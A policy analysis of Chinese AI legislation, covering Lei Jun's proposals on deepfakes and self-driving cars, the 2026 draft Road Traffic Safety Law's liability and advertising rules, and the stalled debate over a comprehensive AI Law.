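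This would help some victims of deepfakes, but the draft is about bullying and treats AI as one way to do it. A deepfake of Lei Jun recommending a product may be fraud or violate Lei's rights without bullying anyone. The main provisions that AsiaOne lists also don't include heavier criminal penalties or new rules of evidence, two of the things Lei most clearly wanted from a new law.

### Lei's timetable for self-driving cars

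Lei's suggestion on cars depends on the difference between driver assistance and self-driving. The industry divides automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed, but a person is still driving. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over within the area or conditions the car was designed for.

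In March 2025, China was running Level 3 trials on public roads and Level 4 demonstrations in dozens of cities. Lei pointed out that the United States, Germany and Japan had already moved to support production of Level 3 cars. He thought Chinese companies could not plan properly because trials covered too few places and times, and nobody knew when the government would allow mass production. So he set target dates for several of his requests.

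| Lei's request in March 2025 | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Provinces recognise each other's tests, by the end of 2025 | More than 57,000 km of roads open for testing and demonstration |
| Mass-produced cars that drive themselves on motorways and in cities, in 2026 | First Level 3 cars running in designated areas |
| Dedicated insurance, before 2026 | Draft law extends compulsory accident insurance to self-driving cars |
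| Legal status, with rules on accidents and liability | Draft law contains a chapter on self-driving cars |
| Strict use of terms such as "intelligent driving", and no exaggerated advertising | Draft law bans false or exaggerated advertising of self-driving functions |

Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) gives the figures on roads and Level 3 cars. They show progress, but we can't tell from the length of the open roads whether a test in one province counts in another. A first batch of cars in designated areas is well short of the mass production Lei wanted. His target date for insurance passed before the draft law appeared.

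### Advertising and the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, less than four weeks after Lei published his suggestions, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. The car's driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. In April the industry ministry met carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what such systems could do or advertise them falsely.

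The crash probably made that warning more urgent, but the problem extended beyond Xiaomi. China News Service (2026) reports that some carmakers had for years presented driver assistance as self-driving and, after accidents, blamed drivers for not taking over in time. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) links the draft law's rules on describing these functions to disputes over such marketing, which critics say contributed to serious accidents. The article does not mention the Xiaomi crash. Lei had asked for honest terminology before the crash, so he was not simply reacting to it.

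A year later, when more than 60% of new Chinese passenger cars had Level 2 assistance, Lei proposed making it a traffic violation for drivers to take their hands off the wheel and eyes off the road while using it. He also wanted carmakers to have clearer duties when promoting these functions and training users. Gasgoo read the proposal partly as a warning to carmakers that oversell their systems. But it could also protect carmakers, because a driver who had let go of the wheel before a crash would have broken the law.

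### The draft Road Traffic Safety Law

The draft law went to the NPC Standing Committee for a first reading on 25 August 2026. It has 170 articles in nine chapters, according to China Daily's *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles* (2026). The committee took public comments until 26 September. In less than a week, over 8,000 people submitted more than 12,000 comments on the whole draft, which also covers electric bicycles and abandoned cars.

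Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily (2026) that the draft before the NPC Standing Committee would recognise self-driving cars in a Chinese statute for the first time. This is close to what Lei meant by legal status. Under the draft, a self-driving car must pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner must register it, before it can use public roads. The manufacturer must make sure the system cannot switch on outside the conditions it was designed for.

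If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation. A company that thinks its system had nothing to do with the violation must prove it. Justice Minister He Rong told the NPC Standing Committee that the public security ministry would lead the drafting of detailed rules on handling violations.

Lei had asked for rules on liability without saying who should be liable. The draft specifies this, and its rule puts a new burden on companies like Xiaomi. The car-industry analyst Wu Shuocheng said in Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026) that companies may have to keep proving their cars are safe and monitor them on the road in real time. Zheng Zhifeng thought the rule would reassure buyers, so it may also help carmakers sell these cars.

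The draft treats cars with only driver assistance as ordinary cars, and does the same for self-driving cars when a person is driving. This partly covers Lei's 2026 request. A driver who watches a video with Level 2 assistance on would break the general rule against distracted driving and, if this caused an accident, could face a fine of 200 to 500 yuan and a three-month suspension. The provisions China Daily describes mention phones, videos and other activities that interfere with safe driving, but not taking one's hands off the wheel.

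The draft matches Lei's 2025 requests on legal status, liability and advertising fairly closely. His suggestion could have contributed, because ministries had well over a year to consider it, but the government had other reasons to act. It was already running Level 3 trials when Lei wrote, and it had set a national standard for classifying automation in 2021. Sixth Tone reports that cities including Beijing and Shenzhen introduced their own rules, and that the lack of a national law led to inconsistent decisions about who was responsible for accidents. Carmakers, courts and insurers would have wanted a national rule.

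The draft leaves some of the hardest liability questions open. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the self-driving provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully cover victim compensation, product liability or criminal liability. They also don't settle who is responsible while control passes between the car and the person. Wang Tiemin, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, wanted responsibility to vary with the level of automation. Zheng was also concerned that a carmaker could switch off or tamper with its system to avoid liability after an accident, and wanted clearer rules on how long companies must keep driving data and how they must protect it from tampering.

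## Who asked for a comprehensive AI law, and where does it stand?

The labelling measures and the draft traffic law each deal with one use of AI. Since 2023 China has also discussed a comprehensive AI Law. Groups of NPC deputies have asked for one every year since then, but as far as the public record shows, none of the technology executives has.

### What the executives asked for

Lei Jun wanted a law on a single problem, such as deepfakes, and Zhou Hongyi wanted regulators to be flexible about ordinary hallucinations. Liu Qingfeng came closest to asking for a comprehensive law, but his 2024 proposal was for a national AGI plan that was mainly industrial. China Daily reported that the plan would cover "legal frameworks" as one item among several.

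*Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) quoted three executives, none of whom called for a comprehensive AI law, though press coverage like this can easily suggest that they did. The March 2025 article reported that lawmakers and political advisers wanted more protections "enshrined in law". Zhou talked about AI making industries more efficient, and Lei complained about videos that imitated his voice. Zhong Zheng of Midea did ask for legislation, but she wanted to amend existing laws such as the Copyright Law to settle who is liable when AI-generated content infringes someone's rights. The broader proposals in the article came from a lawyer and a professor.

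Lei or Liu could still have signed a bill for an AI law without outsiders knowing, because the Standing Committee names only a bill's lead sponsor.

### The deputies' bills

Fang Lan and other deputies submitted a bill for an AI Law in March 2023. According to Wei (2024), in *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023*, they were worried about safety, ethics and privacy, and wanted the law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, set up a suitable regulatory framework, and promote international cooperation and standards.

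Fang Yan's group submitted another bill in 2024. Wei (2025), in *Updates on NPC Delegates’ 2024 Legislative Proposals*, reports that this bill also covered the use and development of AI in general, but emphasized protecting state secrets and preventing AI-enabled espionage. Although the two groups asked for a law with the same name, they seem to have had quite different laws in mind.

Both bills went to the NPC's committee on education, science, culture and public health. In its first reply, the committee said that government agencies had done preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. It promised to urge the agencies to draft faster, so that an AI Law could be added to one of the Standing Committee's yearly plans "when the conditions are ripe".

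According to the second reply, the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had produced a "framework draft". The committee was doing its own research and again promised to press for faster work. The ministry does not appear to have published its draft, and the name suggests an outline more than a finished bill.

Deputies asked for the AI Law again in 2025, but Wei found no meaningful update on it in that year's committee reports. In March 2026, deputies wanted new laws on subjects including AI, the digital economy and national laboratories, according to Guo Zhenhua, who headed the group managing bills at the session (Cao, 2026, *Motions prioritize emerging industries*).

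### The scholars' drafts

Academics have written most of the detailed text in the debate. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law, which appears in translation as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second group, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, produced a rival draft in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) notes that this draft pays special attention to "critical AI" and penalizes companies that do not comply.

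The Chinese title of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* describes it as a suggestion from scholars. The introduction to the English translation calls it a preliminary draft of China's proposed law, which readers could take to mean that the government wrote it. The draft would make developers, providers and users liable for misuse of AI in various situations. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and protect the intellectual property in work made with AI's help. AI companies would probably welcome the last two provisions, so a comprehensive law would not necessarily be bad for them.

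### One law or many?

One argument for an AI Law is that agency rules rank too low. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University made a version of this argument in a China Daily interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They would eventually turn the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Lei had the same complaint about deepfake rules. But the legislature could fix this with several narrow laws, as Lei proposed, so legal rank alone is a weak reason for a single comprehensive statute.

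Overlap between the rules is a better reason for a comprehensive law. A chatbot that gives medical advice, for example, may have to comply with separate rules on generative AI, labelling and personal information. Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Cao that legislators cannot deal with data, personal information and AI in isolation. He praised China's recent data laws but thought they did not form a system. But he asked for a special plan for digital legislation, which need not lead to a single AI Law.

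A comprehensive law could also settle which agency is in charge. In *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) list uncertainty over who regulates AI as one of five faults in China's approach to AI legislation. Drafting is split among several agencies: the science ministry leads on the AI Law, the public security ministry drafted the traffic law, and the internet regulator published the cyberbullying draft. Agencies that expect to lose authority to a lead regulator would have reason to resist one.

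Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, made the fullest official case for waiting. In a July 2024 speech summarised by Geopolitechs (2024), Wang accepted that AI carries risks but warned against exaggerating them, because China could lose its place in the technology race if it worried too much about safety. Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, as an example of how a premature law can harm an industry.

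Wang described several ways to proceed without a general law:

- Officials and courts interpret existing law to deal with pressing problems, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work.
- Local governments or the State Council make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars.
- Where an industry urgently needs legal rules, the legislature passes "small, fast, and nimble" (小快灵) laws or amends existing ones.

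A general AI law would then cover only basic problems common to the whole field.

Eight months later, the lawyer in Cao's article asked for nearly the same thing. Zhang Yi, a CPPCC member and partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, suggested interpreting current laws, issuing official guidance, running pilot programmes, and using local legislation or departmental rules. Zhang also wanted legislation to sort AI applications by risk and set obligations for providers. Zhang could easily have reached these ideas without hearing Wang's speech, but the government's gradual approach predates Zhang's proposal.

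Zhi and Dai add that risks differ so much between industries that a comprehensive law would tend to be too general, while rules for one sector can be more precise. They also think legislators will learn from court cases, local laws and pilot programmes what to put in a national law later. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) similarly argues for small, quick steps, since the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible.

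The argument that AI changes too fast to legislate is strongest against a detailed law. A statute that says who is responsible for what need not go out of date each time models improve. But if the statute is very thin, agencies will still write most of the rules companies must follow, and much of the overlap could remain. Xu and Zhang propose a general law with specific rules beneath it. They want the general law to set a clear minimum for safety and stop officials from treating every problem as a security matter.

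Hardly anyone in this debate rejects a comprehensive law outright, and most of the disagreement is about timing. Zhi and Dai want one once conditions allow, and Wang spoke of how to write one. According to an editor's note to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法:必要性与可行性*, most scholars favour faster legislation but still dispute its aims, structure and rules. The contributors include Yang Jianjun and Zhang Linghan, who had just helped write a draft law, so the contributors were not a neutral sample.

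### The AI Law on official agendas

The State Council's yearly plan lists the laws the government is drafting, and the NPC Standing Committee's yearly plan lists the bills it expects to review. The Standing Committee also has a five-year plan and reports on its work each March. According to NPC Observer, since 2015 it has had to consider deputies' bills and suggestions when it makes its plans, which is why it finalises each yearly plan after the March session.

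The table's 2023 and 2024 entries come from Geopolitechs and Wei. The work report entries come from Cao's *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (2025) and Zhao's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026). The last two rows come from China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) and the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026).

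| Date | Document | Place of AI legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council plan | A draft AI Law is in preparation |
| Autumn 2023 | Standing Committee five-year plan | "Healthy development of AI" is a research project |
| 2024 | Standing Committee plan | The same subject is a backup project |
| May 2024 | State Council plan | A draft AI Law is in preparation |
| March 2025 | Standing Committee work report | More research on AI legislation |
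| March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | More research on AI legislation |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | Faster "comprehensive legislation", but no AI Law among the named drafts |
| May 2026 | Standing Committee plan | "Healthy development of AI" is a backup project |

Officials should research and draft a backup project (预备审议项目), and the Standing Committee may review it if circumstances allow. The 2026 plan has 34 bills in its two main lists, none about AI, and names another 22 laws as backup projects. AI appears after those laws, in a group of subjects with no named law that also includes the tax system, the protection and promotion of agriculture, and online abuse. AI has stayed in the same tier since 2024.

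The State Council's wording on AI legislation has become more ambitious and less specific. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed a draft AI Law by name. Its 2026 plan lists 14 draft laws to submit and 28 more in preparation, but the AI Law is not among them. Instead, the State Council promises in the preface to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". This could mean one statute or a coordinated set of them. The government has not really chosen between the two, since the same passage also promises better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

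The Standing Committee was more cautious that spring. Its chairman, Zhao Leji, told the NPC which laws it would write or revise in 2026, but put AI under "legislative research". Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a worldwide problem and that China had to balance regulating the technology with supporting it.

### The Cybersecurity Law amendment

Meanwhile, the legislature put some AI provisions into an existing law, one of the routes Wang had described. A draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law had its second reading on 24 October 2025. According to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), the draft supported basic AI research, key technologies such as algorithms, and AI infrastructure. It also called for better ethical standards, closer monitoring of security risks and stronger safety regulation.

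The Standing Committee passed the amendment before the end of the year, giving AI governance a basis in national statute, which ranks above the agency rules that Lei had criticised. But the provisions Xinhua described read more like aims for the state than duties for companies, and they would not establish whom a deepfake victim could sue. Zhao's March 2026 account of the amendment mentioned legal accountability, data security and personal information, but not AI.

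### The position in late 2026

Backup projects can move quickly. A revision of the Lawyers Law was on the same backup list in 2026, and the Standing Committee reviewed a draft that August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The project on online abuse, listed next to the AI project, led to the cyberbullying draft in July. The AI project does not appear to have produced a public draft.

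On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, but no AI Law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that at the same meeting the committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

A higher place on the agenda would not guarantee quick progress. The proposed Digital Economy Promotion Law has a stronger position in the five-year plan than AI legislation does, and an NPC committee began drafting it with 18 other agencies in May 2024. Two years later, the Standing Committee's yearly plan did not mention it by name.

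After Wang's speech in July 2024, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI Law for at least two to three years, which has been right so far. Important bills often need two or three readings, so a draft would probably have to reach the Standing Committee during 2027 to pass before the current NPC's term ends in 2028.
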